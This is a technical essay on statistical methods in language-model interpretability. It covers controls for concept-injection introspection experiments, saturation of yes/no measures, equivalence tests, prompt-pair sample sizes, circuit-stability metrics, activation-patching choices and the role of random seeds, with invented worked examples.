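A model can name the injected concept without detecting the injection, because steering towards "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in any answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured this in models that read both images and text. They gave each model a plain grey image and injected a concept, then asked either about injected thoughts or for the first word that came to mind.

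| Model | Claimed an injection | Named the concept when asked about injected thoughts | Named it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

The injections never changed Gemma's answer from "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. Ordinary steering explains only a small part of how often Gemma named the injected concept. Qwen3-VL reported an injection more often, but it named the concept less often than it did on the control prompt, so its "yes" answers are not evidence that it could identify the concept.

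A model that answers correctly may still be responding to something other than the injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed the usual comparison between injected and untouched trials, but they often described these new trials as injections too. When the models were given a separate option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

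Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to something irregular. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) reply that manipulating the text also changes the activations, so a model could have access to its internal state and be confused only about the cause. The control is therefore a serious problem for the claim that the model detects injections, but much less of a problem for the claim that the model detects that its state is unusual, which is roughly what Lederman and Mahowald argue.

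### Comparing changes instead of answers

Target and control questions rarely start from the same point, so the experimenter should compare how much each one changes. Let ℓ be the logit difference between "yes" and "no". The comparison is then

*D* = (ℓ with injection − ℓ without)<sub>target</sub> − (ℓ with injection − ℓ without)<sub>control</sub>

*D* is a difference-in-differences, so it is zero if the injection adds the same amount to ℓ on every question. Suppose ℓ rises from −4 to 1 on the target question and from −5 to −2 on the control. The changes are 5 and 3, so *D* = 2, and a general increase in ℓ could account for three-fifths of the effect on the target question.

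The intervention looks much more specific to the target question when the same data are expressed as percentages. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, the chance of "yes" is 1/(1 + e<sup>−ℓ</sup>). It rises from 2% to 73% on the target question and from 0.7% to 12% on the control. Because the gain is 71 points on the target and only 11 on the control, a general push toward "yes" seems to explain little of the effect.

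This is because adding to ℓ multiplies the odds. Adding 3 multiplies them by e³, or about 20, which raises a probability of 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to only about 2%, but raises a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 83%.

| Chance of "yes" before | After a push of 3 logits | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 83.4% | 63.4 points |
| 50% | 95.3% | 45.3 points |
| 99% | 99.95% | about 1 point |

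Researchers call a question saturated when its answer is so settled that a sizeable push barely changes the percentage. "Can humans breathe underwater?" is a typical example, so it is a weak control if the experimenter only counts answers. If the measured answer starts at 20% on the target question and 0.1% on the control, the same push can raise the target by over 60 points more than the control.

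### Two studies that read the logits

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To avoid relying on sampled answers, they measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is". The target row in the table is for a prompt that included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The control rows give the largest shifts across all the documents they tried with the same question.

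| Question type | Example | Chance of "yes" without injection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | 0.8% | 39.1 points |
| Settled, answer "no" (16 questions) | "Is Australia larger than Asia?" | near 0% | under 0.2 points |
| Settled, answer "yes" (8) | "Is the Earth a planet?" | near 100% | under 0.2 points |
| Debatable (6) | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | around 50% | up to 8.0 points |
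| Confusing (4) | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | unreliable | up to 25.8 points |

The tiny shifts on settled questions are the least informative part of this table, because probabilities near 0% or 100% can barely change even when the logits change a lot. If we treat the averages as a single case, moving from 0.8% to 39.9% requires an increase of about 4.4 logits. The same increase would move a question from 0.002% to 0.16%, a shift of under 0.2 points. Without any document, injection moved the target question only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so in that condition it would have passed as an unaffected control.

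The debatable questions are stronger evidence against a general push. A push of 4.4 logits would raise a question that starts at 50% to about 99%, and these questions moved by 8 points at most. An average of 50% could also come from some questions near 0% and others near 100%, which is a reason to look at each question separately. The confusing questions show that injection does affect answers the model is unsure about. In several conditions they moved more than the target question, so the target's shift in those conditions is weak evidence of detection.

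In a further experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector meant to capture the difference between the ordinary model and a version that misbehaved after fine-tuning. The chance of "yes" rose by 2.0 points on average on questions about the injection, but by 16.6 points on the debatable controls, so they did not interpret the rise as a sign that the model had detected the injection.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) compared logits directly in Llama-3.1-8B. For 40 combinations of layer and strength, they measured the change in ℓ on a question about an injected thought and on factual questions whose answer is "no". The two changes were almost identical, with *D* averaging −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. They also report a correlation of 0.999 between the changes, but this matters less, because the correlation would be perfect even if the target always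 moved twice as much as the control, in which case half of the target's change would be specific to it.

An appendix to the paper gives the same two numbers for a different control question and a different set of layers and strengths. This doesn't support its conclusion that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection, because a general push would produce a value of *D* near zero, as the main text correctly argues. Because the descriptions differ, it is also somewhat unclear which experiment produced the numbers.

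Lindsey found no general bias toward "yes" in the Claude models, whereas Hahami and colleagues found only a general bias in Llama-3.1-8B. Hahami and colleagues suggest that larger models may not have the problem. The different measures could also explain part of the disagreement, because counting "yes" answers to questions with clear answers would miss a shift of one or two logits.

Lederman and Mahowald provide some direct evidence on larger models, however. They converted the activations of intermediate layers into token probabilities, as if each layer were the last. When the model denied detecting an injection, the ratio of the "yes" probability to the "no" probability in these layers was still far above its normal value. (Their paper gives the increase as 10 to 1,000 times in one place and over a million times in another, so only its direction is safe to use.) On the point-blank questions,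 injection mostly left the ratio at or below its normal value.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in another way whether an injected vector biases the model towards "yes". If a vector produces "yes" because it overlaps with a single direction for agreement, reversing it should push the model towards "no". They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detected well and injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection for both directions. A single agreement direction cannot explain those cases, though it may contribute to others.

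### Choosing control prompts with a comparable baseline

The most direct way to avoid saturation is to choose control questions on which the model starts about as close to "yes" as it does on the target question. The experimenter can write many candidates, run them without the intervention, and keep those whose ℓ is within about one logit of the target's. This selection has to happen before anyone sees the effect of the intervention, because afterward it is tempting to keep the controls whose ℓ happened not to change.

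The experimenter must repeat the selection of control questions for each model, because a question that is settled in one model can be unstable in another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list "Can diamonds be destroyed by ordinary household fires?" among the settled questions with the answer "no". Without steering, both models that Lederman and Mahowald studied answered "yes" to it. Under injection, the share of "yes" answers was 51.5% in Qwen and 30.1% in Llama.

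Small changes to the target prompt can also shift its baseline. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with one rewording of the question, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. It named associations such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma-3-27B, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought about as often with an injection (about 40% of trials) as without one (42.3%).

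Even when two questions have matched baselines, a general push towards "yes" may affect one more than the other. Lederman and Mahowald's long prompt probably weakened the push, so the control and target prompts need to match in length and format too. Using several control questions and reporting how much their changes vary also helps. If those changes range from 0 to 3 logits, a target change of 3.5 is less convincing than the controls' average would suggest. A reversed question, such as "Is your processing free of injected thoughts?", is also useful because a push towards "yes" produces the wrong answer.

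Some tasks avoid this problem by not asking a yes-or-no question. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which one, so a general push towards "yes" would not favour any sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown no specific signal on the yes-or-no question, picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, where chance was 20%. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged over all layers and strengths was only 16.8%, where chance was 10%. A failed control can therefore mean that the question elicited the information poorly, rather than that the model lacks it.

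A task that asks a model to locate an injection still needs trials without one. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models choose among ten positions or "none". When the options were the digits in their usual order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose "none" in 70% of trials without an injection. With the digits shuffled, it did so in only 13%. It still located 36% of real injections, more than it would have by guessing, but its choice of a position instead of "none" was almost no evidence that an injection had taken place.

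### Why "no significant change" does not mean "no change"

Papers often report that an intervention had a significant effect on the target question and no significant effect on the controls. This is weaker evidence of specificity than it sounds, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect on the controls.

In another invented example, each condition has 50 trials. "Yes" answers rise from 2 to 10 on the target question and from 2 to 6 on the control. The baselines match, so we can compare percentages.

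| | Without injection | With injection | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4% | 20% | +16 points | +4 to +28 |
| Control | 4% | 12% | +8 points | −3 to +19 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +8 points | −8 to +24 |

These data do not establish that the injection affected the target more than the control. Only the target's change is significant, but the control may have risen by as much as 19 points, and the interval for the difference between the two changes includes zero. The experimenter should test that difference directly rather than infer it from whether each change is significant on its own.

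To argue that a control did not change, the experimenter has to show that any change is too small to matter, which is the purpose of an equivalence test. The experimenter decides how large a change would be acceptable, say 2 percentage points in either direction, and then checks whether the 90% interval for the change lies within that range. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range. With 5,000 trials per condition and rates of 4.0% and 4.4%, the interval would run from about −0.3 to +1.1 points, so the control would pass. With 50 trials per condition, the interval would almost always be too wide to pass.

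Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this kind of test to check whether models can detect an intervention at all. The study asked eight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, whether anything had altered their computation. Ferrara measured how often a trial with an intervention received a higher detection score than one without, counting ties as half. The models scored 50.07% over 11,216 paired trials, where guessing gives 50%, and the equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. This bound is much more informative than "not significant", though it applies only to the models and interventions in the study.

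Ferrara also checked that the method could detect an effect. A model fine-tuned to report such interventions classified all 200 trials correctly, 100 with an intervention and 100 without. Control prompts need a similar check. At some higher strength, the intervention should visibly change the answers to them. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether the answers stayed the same because the intervention is specific or because those answers are hard to change.

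The choice of measure can also hide a change. In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but it was noticeably less confident in that answer after an intervention. Ranking the trials by confidence correctly separated those with an intervention from those without 64.7% of the time.

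## How many prompt pairs are needed, and what does averaging hide?

Patching Louvre activations into the Colosseum prompt gives one measurement of a component's effect. Another pair of landmarks would give a different one, so researchers average over many pairs. They need more pairs when the effect varies more from pair to pair.

Let *X*ᵢ be the component's effect on pair *i*. If the experimenter samples the pairs at random from all the prompts the claim is about, *X* is a random variable with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate of μ from *n* pairs is

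*X̄* = (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of this estimate is σ/√*n*. It is often easier to express it as a fraction of the mean:

standard error / |μ| = CV / √*n*, where CV = σ / |μ|

If the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5, 25 pairs give a standard error of 0.5/5, or 10% of the mean. The same precision takes 100 pairs if the CV is 1, and 400 if it is 2.

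A standard error of 10% of the mean gives a 95% interval of about 20% either side of it. That is precise enough to show that a component matters, but not to rank two components whose effects differ by 10%. When the mean is close to zero, the CV becomes too large to be useful. The experimenter should then choose an absolute standard error, such as 0.1 logits, which requires (σ/0.1)² pairs.

### Exact effects and fast estimates

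Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these effects vary. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: completing "John and Mary" sentences, making a verb agree with its subject, and "greater-than", in which the model continues "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" so that the second year is later.

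The study concerns edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. To measure an edge's exact effect, a researcher replaces only what passes along that edge and runs the model again. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so this takes tens of thousands of runs for every prompt pair. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

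estimated effect = change in the activation × gradient of the output measure

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure responds to a small change in the activation. This rate can vary along the path from one prompt to the other, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several intermediate points.

The CV across prompt pairs was near 0.5 for exact effects and above 1 for EAP estimates. By the formula above, a 10% standard error requires about 25 pairs for an exact effect and more than 100 for an EAP estimate. EAP still takes far less compute, since 100 pairs take about 300 passes, while 25 pairs with exact patching take over 800,000. Averaging over more pairs reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct for EAP estimates being generally smaller than the exact effects.

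Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects only in GPT-2 small. Their plots cover both the name task and the greater-than task, although one passage mentions only the name task and an appendix heading gives the wrong task. They computed no exact effects for verb agreement or for either Llama model, so the figure of 25 pairs may not apply to them.

### Does the search find the same circuit twice?

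A search for a circuit averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest scores. With different prompts, it may keep different edges. The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits *A* and *B* overlap:

*J* = number of edges in both / number of edges in at least one

The Jaccard index *J* is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared edges. Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have *J* = 16/24, or 0.67.

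Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts in three ways: they drew 100 bootstrap samples, generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original dataset but drawn from it at random with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The researchers ran EAP-IG on every version and compared the resulting circuits pairwise.

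| What varied | Mean Jaccard, all settings | Mean Jaccard, the five settings with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The second column allows a direct comparison because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. The bootstrap results range from 0.33 for the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama to 1.00 for the verb-agreement task in GPT-2 small. The score of 1.00 is uninformative because that circuit had only one edge.

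Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating a new one did, possibly because resampling repeats some items. In a large dataset of *n* items, a bootstrap sample misses any given item with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%. Each sample therefore contains about 63% of the original items, and about 8% of the original items appear three or more times. If a few unusual prompts have a large influence, the circuit will depend on how often each of them appears in the sample.

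Repetition probably can't explain the gap between 0.561 and 0.790, though. Simple averages from two bootstrap samples differ about as much as averages from two new datasets of the same size, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. This argument is only approximate here, because keeping the top-scoring edges is not a simple average. Wu and colleagues avoided repetition by drawing four subsamples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000, and EAP-IG still found different circuits in different subsamples. A variant that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step found circuits that were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

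At least part of the gap more likely comes from a difference in the data. For the name task, Méloux and colleagues resampled a dataset from one research group but generated the new datasets with another group's program. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The original dataset gave 65% without resampling, so the bootstrap did not cause the failure. On greater-than, the error rates were similar (21% and 24%), but the bootstrap circuits were still less stable, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.42 against 0.74. The paper does not state the sizes of the datasets, which may also have differed. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers, which are image models, became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. A clean test would draw the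 bootstrap samples and the new datasets from the same generator and make them the same size.

### How much overlap is enough?

Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean Jaccard index of at least 0.8. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. None of the three averages reaches 0.8, though two come very close.

The threshold is a rule of thumb, and it is much harder for small circuits to meet. With the standard settings, the name-task circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama had seven edges. If a second run replaced one of them, the index would be 6/8, or 0.75. The evidence for the threshold comes only from one family of search methods, three tasks with very regular prompts, and models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

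An overlap score is easier to interpret next to other scores from the same model and method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such scores for models that rate text. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–80%, so 80% is about the best anyone could expect. Circuits for different judging tasks overlapped by 24–49%, and random sets of edges by 0.7–5%. After the researchers reworded the instructions and renamed the labels in the prompts, one circuit overlapped with the original about as little as circuits for different tasks did.

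A circuit that is stable across examples may still have little to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. In circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the components common to at least half the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But when circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but neurons common to at least half the examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

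### When different circuits do the same job

A low Jaccard index does not prove that the model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on induction, the task of continuing a repeated pattern. They drew the tokens from four word-frequency bands and added a mixed condition. Three draws per condition for each model gave 75 circuits.

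The circuits had different edges, even across repeated draws from the same band. But a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. They also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those models, both the edges and their effects differed between the rules.

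The direct test is therefore to run each circuit on the other prompts, keeping only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of the selected components. In this experiment, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Changing a prompt's format can matter more than changing the tokens within it. Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one verb-agreement prompt into another prompt to make the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. This is a single case, but it shows that a circuit from one prompt can have the opposite effect on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the tokens and kept the sequence format fixed, so their reassuring result does not cover changes in format.

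### What an average conceals

Suppose we study one attention head in the name task, using invented data for illustration. We run the model on a changed prompt, restore the head's activation from the intact prompt, and measure how many logits this adds to the right name's lead. The prompt pairs use four sentence templates. In half the pairs, the right name comes second in the opening phrase ("John and Mary … John gave"), and in the other half it comes first ("Mary and John … John gave").

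| Template | Right name second | Right name first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −1.1, −0.9, −0.7 | −0.05 |
| Office | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | −1.0, −0.8, −0.6 | 0.05 |
| Park | 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | −1.3, −0.9, −0.5 | 0.00 |
| Letter | 5.0, 5.4, 5.8 | 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 | 4.00 |

The mean over all 24 pairs is 1.0, but it comes entirely from the Letter template. In the other three templates, the head favours whichever name came second, so the effects cancel when we average over both orders, and the mean is exactly zero. The overall mean could therefore be misread as a moderate preference for the right name in every template. If we had used only sentences with the right name second, all 12 effects would have been positive, with a mean of 2.0, and we would have missed that the effect depends on name order in three of the templates.

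Swapping the names is a sensible check on real models too. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt separately in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the name task fell into groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the groups depended more on small differences in wording.

It is useful to report the share of pairs with the expected sign alongside the mean. In the invented data, that share is 15 out of 24, or 62.5%, which is not much above the 50% expected by chance. In the experiments with redefined words, Wang reports that the familiar meaning interfered with the answer in 78–81% of cases, depending on which of four wordings the prompt used, and that the average effect was positive for all four. Together, these results show that the effect does not depend on one wording or a handful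 of words, although about a fifth of cases went the other way.

#### Dividing by a small number

A few pairs can also dominate because of how researchers normalise the effect. A common score divides the restored part of the effect by the total difference between the intact and changed runs:

recovery = (patched − changed) / (intact − changed)

If the two runs barely differ on some pair, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become huge. Wu and colleagues saw this with a similar score, which measures how badly a circuit reproduces the full model (0 is perfect). Most prompts from one template scored well, but one scored 20. As they added edges to that prompt's circuit, its score went from 0.27 to about 80, although adding edges should improve the match. The extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the full model's effect was small, and the raw gap between circuit and model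 was not unusually large on those prompts. Averaging the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing prevents such pairs from dominating the result.

#### Patching in both directions

The table covers only one direction of patching, and the opposite direction can give a different result. In the Letter template, restoring the head added 4.0 to the right name's lead. Suppose that overwriting it in the intact run lowers the lead by only 0.2. The head is then sufficient in that template but hardly necessary, and averaging the two effects to get 2.1 would hide the difference.

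#### Pairs that share a template

The standard error formula assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same template usually aren't. If we treat the 24 invented pairs as independent, the standard error is 0.42 and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9, so the effect looks significant. Using the four template means as the data instead gives a standard error of 1.0 and an interval from −2.2 to 4.2. The second calculation is the right one for a general claim about sentences of this kind, because another template could behave like Letter or like the other three.

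For *m* pairs per template, the effective number of independent pairs is roughly

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the effects of two pairs from the same template. Take 100 pairs from four templates with ρ = 0.5. Then *n*ₑ = 100/13, or about 8. Adding more names to the same four templates would never raise it above 8, while 100 pairs from 100 templates would count in full.

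A bootstrap should also draw whole templates, each with all its pairs. In the invented data, the chance that four draws all miss Letter is (3/4)⁴, or 32%, so the mean is within 0.05 of zero in nearly a third of the resamples. Drawing individual pairs would hide this, because almost every resample would include some Letter pairs. Even the correct bootstrap gives only a rough answer with four templates, so it is better to write more templates.

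Other features that pairs share need the same treatment. Wang used each of 176 items in four wordings. This gives 704 observations per model but far fewer independent ones, so Wang clustered the standard errors by item. For the patching experiment, Wang also randomly split the items 200 times into one set for choosing where to patch and a held-out set for testing. Patching three positions beat patching the best two on the held-out items in 83–100% of the splits, depending on the model.

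### The changed prompt and the measure

More pairs do not help if the results depend on how the experimenter changes the prompt or scores the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is an early systematic study of these choices. To remove information from a prompt, Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a word with a similar one, as in the Colosseum and Louvre pair, with adding large random noise to the word's initial vector.

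In GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of five neighbouring MLP layers on prompts about facts had a clear peak in effect around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise. Earlier researchers had taken this layer as the place where the model recalls facts. The peak mostly disappeared when the prompts were corrupted by replacing words instead. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. The two methods also identified different attention heads in the name task.

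Noise appears to damage the mechanism as well as remove the information. On intact prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the heads that normally guide them brought back the full logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement where possible, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

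Zhang and Nanda did not detect head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small when they measured its effect by probability. This head lowers the score of the right name. After word replacement, the right name had a probability of only 3%, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here required a drop of 2.7 points, and the measured drop was 2.2 points. They did detect the head with the logit difference, which has no such floor. The same problem occurs with saturated control prompts.

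The results also depended on which words were replaced. Changing the second mention of the repeated name revealed only one of the three main copying heads, while changing the two names in the opening phrase revealed all three with almost every method. The two experiments trace different things, because the first change affects the information about which name is the answer and the second affects the names themselves.

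Later work extends this to automated searches, where the effects of these choices accumulate. Méloux and colleagues changed one setting at a time in the instruction-tuned Llama, including the scoring method and the replacement activations. On the greater-than task, overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. In Li and Subramani's comparison of EAP-IG with another method for estimating importance, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

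One response is to report how often each edge appears instead of reporting a single circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) defines an edge's stability as the share of analysis settings that select it. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80%. Those seven are the safest to report, although a high share shows only that an edge is stable across the settings tested.

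For a single effect, it is enough to repeat the analysis with a second reasonable measure. Wang scored answers by total log-probability and by average log-probability per token. The effect kept the same sign in 43 of 44 combinations of model and type of redefinition. The exception was the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on words redefined as their opposites, where the effect went from +0.34 to −0.59.

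## Which random seeds should be varied, and what does each one test?

Using more prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts, but most experiments involve other random draws too. "Five seeds" in a paper may mean five random samples of prompts, five random control directions or five trained models, and each supports a different claim.

| Seed | What a new draw changes | What agreement across draws supports | What it leaves open |
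|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling | Which prompts enter the experiment | The effect holds for other prompts from the same source | Other templates and other models |
| Data split | Which items choose the site or direction, and which test it | The result does not depend on a lucky division of the data | Data from elsewhere |
| Control direction | The random vector or set of heads | The target differs from typical random controls | Controls with more structure, such as another task's vector |
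| Ablation mask | Which weights or units a partial ablation sets to zero | The effect belongs to the component, not to one subset of it | Complete removal |
| Training of the interpretability tool | The starting weights of a tool such as a sparse autoencoder | The feature is not an accident of one copy of the tool | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Fine-tuning | The starting weights of any added parts, and the order of the data | The fine-tuning recipe tends to produce the effect | Other recipes and base models |
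| Pretraining | The base model's starting weights, the order of its data, or both | This architecture and data tend to produce the mechanism | Other architectures and data |
| Token sampling | Which tokens the model picks | The measured rate is precise for this model and these prompts | Other prompts and other training runs |

A new pretraining run requires new fine-tuning, a retrained autoencoder and recomputed steering vectors. Redrawing the prompts or the sampled tokens leaves the model's weights unchanged, so even a thousand answers from one fine-tuned model can't show how much results would vary between fine-tuning runs.

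Other steps involve no random draw. An ablation that removes every weight in a component needs no random mask. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so fitting it to the same data from a new starting point gives the same direction. Five seeds that differ only in a step like this produce the same result five times, so they count as one run.

### When one seed redraws several things

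In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a linear map between two language models' activations to transfer directions found in one model to the other. They measured recovery, the effect of the transferred direction as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own direction. For each of their five seeds, they redrew the prompts that defined the direction, the prompts used to fit the map, the data split and the random control directions.

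| Direction carried over | Task prompts added to fit the map | Mean recovery | Range of the five seed means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 harmful and 16 harmless | 102% | 99–108% |
| Refusal | 256 of each | 102% | 101–104% |
| Correct answers to science questions | 10 questions per dataset | 43% | 14–65% |
| Correct answers to science questions | 200 questions per dataset | 88% | 84–95% |

The narrow ranges are good evidence that none of the redrawn items mattered much, since variation from any of them would have widened the range. The range of 14–65% is harder to interpret because the seeds changed several things together. The number of prompts for the map is probably the cause of the wide range, because it is the only thing that differs between the last two rows. An experimenter would have to redraw one item at a time to be sure.

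All five seeds used the same evaluation prompts, so the results do not show whether recovery would be the same on other evaluation prompts. The refusal ablations used only one seed.

Repeating the experiment also exposed a flaw in the original run, which had used the first prompts on the list instead of a random selection. In the film-review sentiment task, the smallest prompt sets in that run contained only positive reviews, which produced an irregular curve that did not appear with the other four seeds.

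Supporting a claim about other models requires testing more models. Adding seeds or more pairs of the same models is not a substitute. Armstrong and colleagues tested up to 110 ordered pairs, all drawn from the same 11 models. Intervals that accounted for this overlap were two to three times as wide as those that treated the pairs as independent.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds for classifiers that predicted from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. For the causal tests, which included steering and erasing the relevant directions, it fixed one seed and relied on a large held-out sample, with 617 items for steering. A large sample does not show how much random control directions differ from one another, or whether a search for the causal subspace would find the same subspace from a different starting point.

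The classifiers' stability across seeds is weak evidence that the causal tests are stable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers' scores had a standard deviation below 0.02 across seeds in 10 of the 11 models. But when Cho and colleagues applied classifiers trained on one dataset to another, the standard deviation was about 0.20 in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Since the variation can depend this much on which measure is used, it has to be measured separately for the causal tests.

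### Ablation masks

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of a model's weight matrices to zero and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. They tested whether damage to attention and damage to the MLPs cause different symptoms. When they removed 25%, 50% or 75% of a matrix, they chose the weights with a random mask. In the main experiment, they drew one mask for each combination of model, layer, matrix and severity.

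One experiment tested how much the choice of mask mattered by drawing several masks at 75% severity in Gemma-3-1B-IT. It compared one attention matrix, the key matrix, with the MLP matrices.

| What they compared | Distance between attention and MLP damage | Distance between masks in the same matrix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features, such as length and repetition | 2.51 | 2.42 | 1.04 |
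| Scored symptoms | 0.173 | 0.135 | 1.27 |

Damaging two different matrices also involves two different masks, so this ratio would be about 1 if the type of component made no difference. If we assume, roughly, that component and mask contribute independently to the squared distance, the component accounts for about 7% of it on surface features and 39% on scored symptoms. A difference between one damaged attention matrix and one damaged MLP matrix could therefore easily come from the masks.

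Roll and colleagues conclude that their results did not depend critically on the seed. That seems right for their main result, which averages over 360 combinations of model, layer and severity. Each partial ablation used a new mask, so much of the mask noise averages out. The best evidence comes from the ablations that removed whole matrices, which require no mask. In those, the average symptom profiles for attention and MLP damage were 8.05 percentage points apart, compared with 3.73 over all severities. A single partial mask is not enough, however, to support a claim about one layer of one model.

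### Why more samples cannot replace a second training run

Suppose we measure an intervention's effect in *R* training runs, using the same *P* prompts in each run and *K* sampled answers per prompt. A simple model of each measurement is

effect = overall mean + deviation of this run + deviation of this prompt + residual

If the deviations are independent, the variance of the average effect is

variance = run variance / *R* + prompt variance / *P* + residual variance / (*R* × *P* × *K*)

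The standard error is the square root of this variance. The run term does not depend on the number of prompts or samples, so only more training runs can reduce it.

In this invented example, the effect is measured in percentage points. The run variance is 16 (a standard deviation of 4 points), the prompt variance is 400, and the residual variance is 1,600.

| Runs | Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total answers | Variance | Standard error |
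|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 16 + 4 + 16 = 36 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 16 + 4 + 0.16 = 20.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 16 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 16.4 | 4.1 |
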